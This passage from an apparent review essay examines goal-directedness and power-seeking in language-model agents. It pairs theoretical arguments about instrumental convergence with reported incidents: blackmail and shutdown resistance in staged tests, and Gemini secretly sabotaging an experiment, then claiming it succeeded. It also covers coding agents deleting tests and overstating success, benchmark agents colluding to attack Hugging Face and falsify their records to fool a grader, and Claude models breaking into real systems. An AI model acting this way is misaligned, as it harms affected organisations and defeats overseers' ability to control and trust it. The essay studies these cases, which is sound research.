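In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of about 10 per cent, so it needs to measure several times. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate a block's height, which shows how accurate it can be. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it always measured that carefully. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, careful ones would average 17.4, and the model's actual towers average 16.8. Its goal-directedness is then (16.8 − 15) / (17.4 − 15), or 0.75.

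Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others, which involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height. Most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap.

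*GDM paper*, an online critique of the study, reports scores above 95 per cent for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 and above 70 for GPT-4, and concludes that the test is already too easy to track further progress. Everitt and colleagues emphasise the remaining shortfall, which was largest when models had to gather information. Both descriptions are fair, but the models are from early 2025 and the tasks involve no more than five blocks, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current coding agent behaves over several hours.

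The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be careless, or it may have learned in training to finish quickly. Everitt and colleagues mention the second possibility and point out that people also trade off their goals against background aims such as saving energy.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to distinguish failures caused by a lack of effort from those caused by a mistaken picture of the situation. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, navigate grids with walls. The model chose the best available move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring one direction, as the CoinRun program may have been.

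The researchers then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions got about 70 per cent of the squares right but showed the model's position and the goal only roughly. On average, 58 per cent of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the reconstructed grid. This suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate map of the grid. The evidence is not conclusive, because simple attempts to edit the relevant activity did not reliably change the model's moves.

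In another test by Arghal and colleagues, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it learned a habit from text much like the one that the program in the chest game learned from reward training.

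Models can also keep pursuing a goal when they should stop. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-operating agents on tasks where carrying on would be unsafe, unreliable or impossible. On average, the agents showed an intention to carry on 80.8 per cent of the time. Some small models seemed safer only because they often failed to finish what they had started. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out this fault, so the figure doesn't show how common it is in everyday use. The finding is compatible with Everitt and colleagues' results, since a model that doesn't stop to check its measurements may also not check whether the task makes sense.

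### A given goal, a habit or a lasting aim

Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. If the user asked for all the tests to pass by any means, the agent may be pursuing the goal it was given, and a clearer request should stop it. If training has left the agent with a habit, it may delete tests even when the user wants them kept, but only in situations that resemble its training. If the agent has a stable aim, such as getting a high score from any grader, it should pursue that aim in other work and by other means. It might flatter a human judge or falsify a database, and it would sacrifice the user's goal when that goal conflicted with its own.

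There is good evidence that language models pursue the goals users give them, usually well but not always as fully as they could, and that training leaves them with habits nobody intended. The evidence that they acquire stable aims nobody chose is much weaker. The best example is Anthropic's reward-seeking model, which pursued reward in several ways but still behaved well when there was no clear grader. A will to survive, which Harari attributes to AI agents, would have to persist across tasks to count as such an aim.

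Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, similarly thinks a system has more agency if it reliably pursues coherent goals in many environments. He knew of no tests of whether AI systems could reflect on their goals and change them. That ability matters because a goal the designers didn't choose isn't necessarily one the system chose. The CoinRun program ran to the end of the level because the coin had been there in training, and it had no way to reconsider.

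## Would a system that pursues goals seek power?

According to a well-known argument, a system could have a harmless goal, chosen by its designers, and still try to gain power. A robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, and a coding agent can finish more repairs with a faster computer, more money and access to more accounts. Power-seeking here means gaining or keeping such advantages because they help with many different goals. It doesn't require ambition, malice or a desire to survive for its own sake.

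### The argument from instrumental convergence

In *The basic AI drives*, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) predicted that advanced systems would generally protect themselves from harm and their goals from modification, and would acquire resources. He argued that even a system with harmless goals could cause harm.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard version of this idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), using two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. One of his examples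 is a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π. More computers would let it calculate more digits, and people might get in its way and are made of material it could use.

To get from these theses to a catastrophe, the argument needs further premises, which the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out. The whole argument goes roughly as follows:

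1. People will build highly capable systems that pursue goals and plan ahead.
2. Whatever its goal, such a system will usually have a better chance of achieving it with more resources, more access and more time in operation.
3. Such a system will therefore tend to pursue these things.
4. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and developers cannot be confident before release that they have trained this tendency out.
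5. A system with abilities well beyond people's could succeed, and its success would take control away from people or harm them in some other way.
6. Building such systems therefore risks a catastrophe.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2 alone. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. To predict whether a system will seek power, we need to know how often that is its best option, given what the system would have to give up and what else it could do.

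### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied this problem mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Alex Turner, the lead author, later warned against assuming that systems trained on reward will want reward. In the paper, they consider systems that always follow the best possible policy for their reward, and examine what those policies have in common across different rewards.

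Suppose that a system can switch off, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and choose among three other permanent outcomes. We don't know its goal, so we treat the values of the four outcomes as independent random draws from the same distribution. Each outcome then has a 1/4 chance of being the most valuable. Switching off is best only if its single outcome comes top, so staying on is best with probability 3/4. With *n* outcomes behind "on", the probability is

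*n* / (*n* + 1)

which is 9/10 for nine outcomes and 99/100 for ninety-nine. The system doesn't have to value being on. It stays on because the outcome it values most is probably one that it can reach only by staying on.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [best possible return from *s* − reward in *s* itself]

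where γ is the discount factor and the average is over the rewards the system might have. The formula leaves out the reward in *s* itself because the system is already there and can't affect it. The fraction at the front turns a long stream of rewards into an amount per step.

If the values in the example are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The "on" state has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. A system with more outcomes to choose from has more power because the best of them is worth more on average.

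The result doesn't depend on drawing values at random. Any four different values, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and only 6 of these give the highest value to switching off. In the other 18, the system does best by staying on. Turner and colleagues are counting rearrangements like these when they write that optimal policies "tend" to seek power. Their theorems apply when the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, and in general they guarantee only that at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The majority can therefore be much smaller than the 3/4 in this example.

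The result applies to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on a single final screen, but a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other situations. Avoiding immediate death is therefore best under most possible rewards for a system that maximises its average reward over the long run, even though most of those rewards don't resemble the game's real score.

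More power doesn't always make a choice better, so the theorem is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, yet the second move is better with probability 2/3. Similarly, flying to a large hub airport keeps more destinations open to a traveller, but a direct flight to the place she wants to visit is better.

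### Training does not draw goals at random

In the example, switching off is just another outcome with a random value, but developers can train a system to switch off when asked. Suppose the values are still spread evenly between 0 and 1, and training then adds 0.5 to the value of switching off. Staying on is then best only 27 per cent of the time, instead of 75. If staying on allowed more outcomes, this figure would rise, but never above 50 per cent, because half the time switching off is worth more than 1, the most any other outcome can be worth.

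Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this objection with a different example. He could help an old lady cross the street or rob her, and he values helping far more. If we swapped the values he places on these options, he would prefer to rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the number of rearrangements of his values that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime. Counting rearrangements is therefore weak evidence of what a particular system will do, or what it might have done if its training had gone slightly differently.

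Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Training can also push towards power-seeking. A coding agent that earns reward only for finished tasks gets nothing if somebody switches it off halfway. If this lowers the value of switching off by 0.5 in the example, staying on is best 98 per cent of the time. The theorem can't be used to determine which direction is more realistic, because it doesn't model training.

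Thorstad thinks that language models give some reason for optimism. In a story by Stuart Russell, a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would do this given the same goal. It answered that it would not, because the purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering. He concludes that such models understand the limits people leave unstated, and so are much less likely to misread a badly worded goal in this way.

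The refusal shows that the model could recognise the plan as wrong, but not that it would avoid a harmful shortcut during a long task. In Anthropic's experiment on cheating, the model behaved well in conversation but not in tasks with tools. Thorstad also argues that known cases of systems learning the wrong goal are far too mild to support fears of catastrophe, and that many involve very simple programs. Anthropic's reward-seeking model is a more serious case than a game program that collects too many keys, but it is still far from a system that would disempower humanity.

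### Does it matter how we count the outcomes?

Thorstad's other objection is to the assumption that "off" leads to a single outcome. He imagines replacing that outcome with Dreamland, a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The system can move freely among these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland has nine states and "on" still leads to three outcomes, staying on is best with probability 3/12, so by the theorem's reasoning most systems would choose Dreamland.

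If this is right, developers can solve the problem easily by offering every system a Dreamland. If it is wrong, the likely reason is that a sophisticated system would value all the dreams about equally. Nine outcomes with the same value count as one, which brings the probability back to 3/4. But the system might also value the three outcomes behind "on" about equally, and if those counted as one too, the probability would be 1/2. The answer depends on which differences matter to the system, and we can't discover that by counting states.

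This weakens the theorem more than the informal argument. A system that has to fetch coffee or calculate digits of π can't do either in Dreamland, however many dreams there are. Staying on is useful to it because of what its goal requires. The informal argument therefore needs assumptions about which goals systems are likely to have, although Bostrom's version appeared to work for almost any goal.

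### How strong is the bias?

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent system's goals are random, and still finds less convergence than Bostrom claimed. If a system has only two options and no choices to make afterwards, random goals are equally likely to favour either. In the example, if staying on led to one of the three outcomes by chance instead of letting the system choose, it would be better than switching off only half the time. The probability rises to 3/4 because the system can choose among the outcomes later.

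Gallow does find that a system with random goals is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to keep its present goals, and to choose actions that allow more choices later. He illustrates the third bias with a game in which the system is offered one prize a day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and the system has no reason to expect one to be better than another, there is only a 1/10 chance that it wants the first one most, so it will probably wait.

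A system biased towards having more choices may still risk its own destruction. In another of Gallow's examples, a system can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a 1-in-6 chance of destruction. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. The system's goals are random and can concern the route it takes as well as the final result. Most of its possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so a system that can commit to a plan will probably play. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

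He also points out that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either. Tarsney thinks the exact probability matters less when the stakes are this high, because even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

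Tarsney defends part of the original claim. He describes an agent's power as the range of results it can bring about, including how likely it can make each one. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more. If the position offers more in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it. Survival usually fits this description, because a system that stays on can often get the same result as switching off by doing nothing. Gallow's roulette game involves a trade-off, because the system gains later choices only by risking destruction.

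Most real choices involve trade-offs too, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets one of the other three at random. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the others should prefer the first position, because it can avoid that outcome completely. But if an agent cares only about getting one outcome, it should prefer the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. No ranking of the two positions by power would predict both agents' preferences.

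The ranking becomes clear when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would be tempted by this, unless it already expected to do very well without such power or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. In a world of many competing people, companies and AI systems, where nobody can hope for near-absolute power, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence. The argument is therefore most convincing for systems far more capable than everyone around them.

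### Having options and taking control from people

The theorem defines power only by what the system can achieve. A system could gain power in this sense by learning a language or charging its battery, without taking anything from anyone. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they will all accept any topping one of them suggests. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing the others' power.

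Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They write that they do not yet understand when power-seeking in their sense would disempower others. Gallow adds that a world without people might offer a system fewer choices, because other agents tend to create decisions for it to make.

Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would be useful to many agents, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, he wants his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people want to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, and he thinks neither the theorem nor the informal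 arguments establish it.

This is a good objection to treating catastrophe as the default result, but it is less reassuring about smaller conflicts, because some kinds of power are hard to share. If a system can prevent its operators from switching it off, they have lost control over whether it runs. Tarsney suggests that power becomes at least partly a contest whenever agents want different things and won't defer to each other. A coding agent that copies a password to finish a repair has also taken some control from the password's owner, even though it has no use for wider control. The argument for this kind of power-seeking needs much weaker premises than the argument for a takeover.

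### Which features of agency the argument needs

A system has reason to keep its options open only if it plans ahead and considers more than its next reward. In the on-or-off example, suppose that the discount factor is 0 and that the system gets a separate random reward immediately after staying on. The system compares this reward with the one for switching off and ignores the three outcomes that follow. Either reward is equally likely to be higher, so the probability that the system prefers to stay on falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

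The system's goal must also last as long as the plan. A user can supply the goal, and a harness can keep it in place for hours. A goal that lasts for one task gives the system a reason to seek power only during that task.

Omohundro and Bostrom went further and predicted that systems would actively protect their goals. Gallow finds some support for this in a case where a system can either keep its present goals and later choose between two prizes, or adopt new goals that will make it take the first prize. Two of the three possible outcomes require keeping its goals, so a system with random preferences keeps them with probability 2/3. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal to fail at pursuing. A commenter in an online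 discussion of the paper replied that developers will probably build systems whose present preferences also cover the future, as people's do. Such a system would have a reason today to prevent its goals from changing tomorrow. But resources and continued operation are useful for any goal that lasts long enough, whether or not the system would defend it.

Finally, a system needs a way to act in the world and enough information about the world to work out what it could do with more access. A weak planner with access to a company's servers and bank account has more opportunity to gain power than AlphaZero does.

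The argument doesn't require consciousness, life or reflection on reasons. In the example, R-Max, the simple program that plans from two tables, would stay on whenever staying on led to the highest reward it had recorded, without feeling anything or reflecting on its reasons. Dung doesn't make consciousness a condition even for acting for reasons, the most demanding part of his account of agency, although he considers the question open.

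A sceptic could therefore be right that no machine is an agent in the full sense without answering the argument. Machines may lack self-reflexivity, as Margaryan argues, and language models may have no norms of their own, as Barandiaran and Almendros argue, but a system can plan to get a password without either. To answer the argument, the sceptic would have to show that these systems plan too poorly or have too little reach to gain power, or that they have been trained well enough to give it up when asked.

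## What do the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show?

Researchers have tested whether language-model agents give up control when asked, mostly by telling an agent that somebody is about to replace it or switch it off. They designed these situations to provoke the agents. In 2026, some agents also broke into real computer systems in situations nobody had planned, during tests that their developers had meant to isolate.

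### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic published the best-known staged test, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. According to The Decoder, the researchers had 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other companies work as email agents in simulated firms. The models could read sensitive messages and send emails without approval. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an extramarital affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

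In a version of the scenario where nobody was going to replace the model and the company's plans didn't conflict with the goal in its prompt, no model resorted to blackmail. An instruction not to use people's private affairs as leverage made blackmail much rarer but did not eliminate it. The models therefore seem to have used blackmail as a means to an end, as the instrumental convergence argument predicts.

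Critics have objected that the scenario was contrived. The emails put the shutdown and the affair side by side, and the researchers had closed off the gentler ways of preventing the replacement, as Anthropic acknowledged. Anyone reading these emails in a novel would expect a character to use the affair, and a network trained on novels may write that scene because it is the likely next one. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a broader criticism, comparing research on scheming AI to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in the animals.

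Anthropic's later explanation partly supports the critics. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now thinks the blackmail came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says its newer models no longer do it. If that is right, the blackmailer was a character the model had learned from stories, and further training could remove it.

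It is also unclear how much the models suspected that they were being tested. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the manager in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. It may have behaved better when it thought it was being tested. But runs that would have ended in a refusal anyway may also have been more likely to include a remark that the situation looked artificial.

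### Models that prevented their own shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit in California, used a simpler test in 2025. A model had to solve a series of easy maths problems by running commands on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down, so the model could finish the series only by interfering with the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs despite being instructed to allow itself to be shut down. Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, reported rates of up to 97 per cent for some combinations of model and wording.

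Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, because they required the model both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without specifying which mattered more. When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade's results also depended heavily on wording. Models resisted more when the prompt suggested that they would never run again. Oddly, they were less likely to obey the instruction to allow the shutdown when it was in the developer's part of the prompt than when it was in the user's.

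A system with a strong and stable desire to survive should be harder to talk out of resisting shutdown. The results better fit a system that is trying to finish its task and treats shutdown as an obstacle. This is still a problem, because the argument about power-seeking doesn't depend on a desire to survive for its own sake. But the results suggest that giving the system a clear order of priorities can solve much of the problem in simple cases.

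### New tests and how far they carry over

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in newer models. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The scenario's record showed that Gemini had objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself, and that the project leader had overruled it and restricted its posts. Gemini secretly altered the experiment so that it had no effect, then reported that the experiment had succeeded. It admitted this only when the leader asked pointed questions.

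Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11. Only one of the eleven other models hid what it had done, in a single run, but every model sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. Because the samples are small, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, running from about 34 to 74 per cent for 11 out of 20 and from 0 to 16 per cent for 0 out of 20. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario by repeatedly testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn against using the results to rank models.

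In this scenario, Gemini acted against the people it worked for because of a moral objection, not to protect itself. This looks more like autonomy of goals than blackmail does. However, the researchers had written the objection into the project's history, so Gemini adopted a position that was already in the text.

Tests like these may exaggerate how badly models behave in real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in actual use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results, and telling it the wrong purpose made them worse. Other tests could make models look better behaved than they are. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation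 awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that awareness of being in a test shaped a choice in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and that the company said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

Records of ordinary use avoid this difficulty. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2 per cent of them and severe overstatement of success in about another 2 per cent. For example, one agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then said it had converted the tests. These rates are far below 96 per cent, but a company that ran 10,000 such sessions a month would get about 200 cases of each kind.

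At least one agent has also done something similar to blackmail outside a simulation. Lynch and colleagues write that an autonomous agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, and a volunteer who maintained the program rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting the change. Anthropic had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments when it reported its blackmail tests in 2025.

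### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges. Each agent had to obtain a secret code from a target program by exploiting a specified flaw. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the challenges could not be solved in the required way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

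The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control such systems. They found that about 95 per cent of the agents involved used an unreleased research model and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one.

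The incident began with agents that had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in a shared internal service, and one left a message there asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. Over five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. At the attack's peak, over 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board took part.

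The agents worked out early how to produce the secret codes without solving the challenges. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their records and reject any code they had obtained the wrong way. Much of what they did over the following days, including the break-in, was an attempt to fool this grader. OpenAI was not using one, so the agents could have scored full marks by handing in the codes.

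Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 66 wanted login details or equipment that the group could share. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. The model classified the scoring as the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions for about 30 per cent, though the investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

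The agents also divided up the work. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts of theirs on to others. Some agents acted as recruiters. They looked for agents whose budgets were nearly used up and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably end their runs. Groups of agents worked on altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsified passages. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents wanted to deceive the automatic grader and often tried to get past automated security checks, but seldom tried to hide from people.

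Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. These doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent declined to take part. Another was asked to consent to a plan to email a researcher for access to data. It vetoed the plan, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, but none that tried to do so.

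Most of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Agents had also compromised OpenAI's own systems, and that compromise continued after the period the investigators examined.

The investigation had serious limits. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI to review some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published account, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. They also did not study how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done anything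 worse.

### Claude's break-ins and a false police tip

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found a fourth in transcripts that this search had missed, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. All four incidents happened in hacking exercises that the partner had built, and the prompts told Claude it had no internet access.

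In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and Claude used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Earlier in the same run, it had looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account.

Claude wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic took these statements largely at face value, but by September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue. When researchers restarted the run from various points and made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude usually carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

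The other models reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, though it usually kept going when researchers reran the episode. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task but had no way to do so, and then broke into other organisations' systems.

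Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious cases. Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that normally required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

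According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia through a form on a police website. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page about the murder contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

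Two weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discussed tests in which the British institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. One partner's mistake therefore does not fully explain the earlier incidents.

### Four explanations

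Many AI safety researchers see these events as an early loss of control. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and thought there might not be another. These researchers think that developers don't yet know how to make agents want what people want, and that the problem will get worse as agents become more capable and learn to reason covertly.

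This view explains why knowing that the attack was out of bounds made so little difference to the agents, and why none of them alerted anyone. It also gives weight to the fact that agents which OpenAI had tried to keep apart found each other and organised themselves. It explains less well why their aims were so narrow and why they made so little effort to hide from people. The view would be much less convincing if more capable agents with wider access overstepped their limits less often. There is already a little evidence of this. In Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. But the newer models always wrote first that the situation was simulated, so they might behave differently in a real one.

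Newport (2026), in *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?*, blames OpenAI. He writes that a harness prompted a language model for plans and carried them out, and that the plans involved hacking because the test was for hacking. He cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned of a possible "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were unsurprised when one happened. In a later essay, he adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that models trained on science fiction tend to write like the machines in it.

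He is right that OpenAI chose to run powerful tools without supervision. But the test's instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw, so OpenAI had not asked them to break into another company. His description of a swarm as one loop starting others doesn't fit this case, because OpenAI had started the agents separately and had not meant them to communicate. He is also right that quotations from the agents' reasoning can mislead, but the investigators had the agents' messages and actions as evidence too. If models were merely unpredictable, we would expect hundreds of them to do many different things, but they mostly pursued the same aim.

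If Newport is right, good supervision and restricted tools should be enough to prevent such incidents, whichever model is used. Agents that kept overstepping their limits despite these safeguards would be evidence against his view. So would large differences between models in the same harness, such as Anthropic's figures of 80 and 30 per cent.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take a middle position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they agree with security experts that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they don't think old security methods will be enough for more capable agents. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and would rather spend additional money on controlling agents than on improving their goals. They admit they were too confident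 that companies would take basic precautions.

Kapoor and Narayanan's view explains why the damage was limited and why the worst incidents happened in badly isolated tests. It also leads to practical advice that doesn't depend on what the agents "really" wanted. Its weakness is that control can depend on the agents' reasoning. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted Claude's reasoning about a simulation. Another Anthropic monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour. Kapoor and Narayanan expect dangerous behaviour to become obvious while agents are still far from causing serious harm. A disaster without smaller incidents beforehand, or an attack by agents that got past several well-built layers of control, would count against this view.

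Archer and Suhendra think the blackmail tests and the Hugging Face attack both show the limits of AI's generality. In their view, the models were extending a plot they couldn't question.

The false police tip illustrates the supposed limit, a failure to step back and question a plan. Claude had nothing to gain from the tip and apparently carried on because filling in a form was a plausible example task. Many of OpenAI's agents knew their task was impossible but treated this as one more obstacle. But a few agents did step back. One refused to join the attack, another vetoed the email, and the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to stop. If future agents reliably abandon impossible or pointless tasks in unfamiliar situations, the limit will have been a temporary weakness. In any case, an agent that doesn't question its plan can still harm the people whose computers it targets.

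### Autonomy, goals and power

The incidents leave little doubt that current agents can have a great deal of operational autonomy. In the four break-ins that Anthropic described, Claude worked for about 10 to 34 hours per run with no person taking part. OpenAI's agents kept projects going for days and handed unfinished work to successors. Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached the same results alone, even if it had run for a very long time.

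There is much less evidence that the systems set their own goals. Nearly everything they did served the goal of passing a test that people had given them, though they chose forbidden ways to pass it. Anthropic likewise found no sign that Claude had any goal beyond its assigned task in the four break-ins.

OpenAI's agents helped one another, which is the best candidate for a goal that nobody assigned. Many shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and some gave up their own chance of passing. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run for an experiment after other agents urged it to. It had weighed its own task against the good of the group, but it also wrote that its prospects were probably close to zero already, because it thought the grader would disqualify it. One researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain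 cases, and they may have treated each other's requests as instructions. The helpfulness could therefore be another habit from training that carried over to a new situation.

The agents clearly sought power as a means to an end. They collected login details and took control of other people's computers because these might be useful for many tasks, and Mythos 5 looked for money for a similar reason. The instrumental convergence argument predicts this behavior, and a goal that lasted for one task was enough to produce it.

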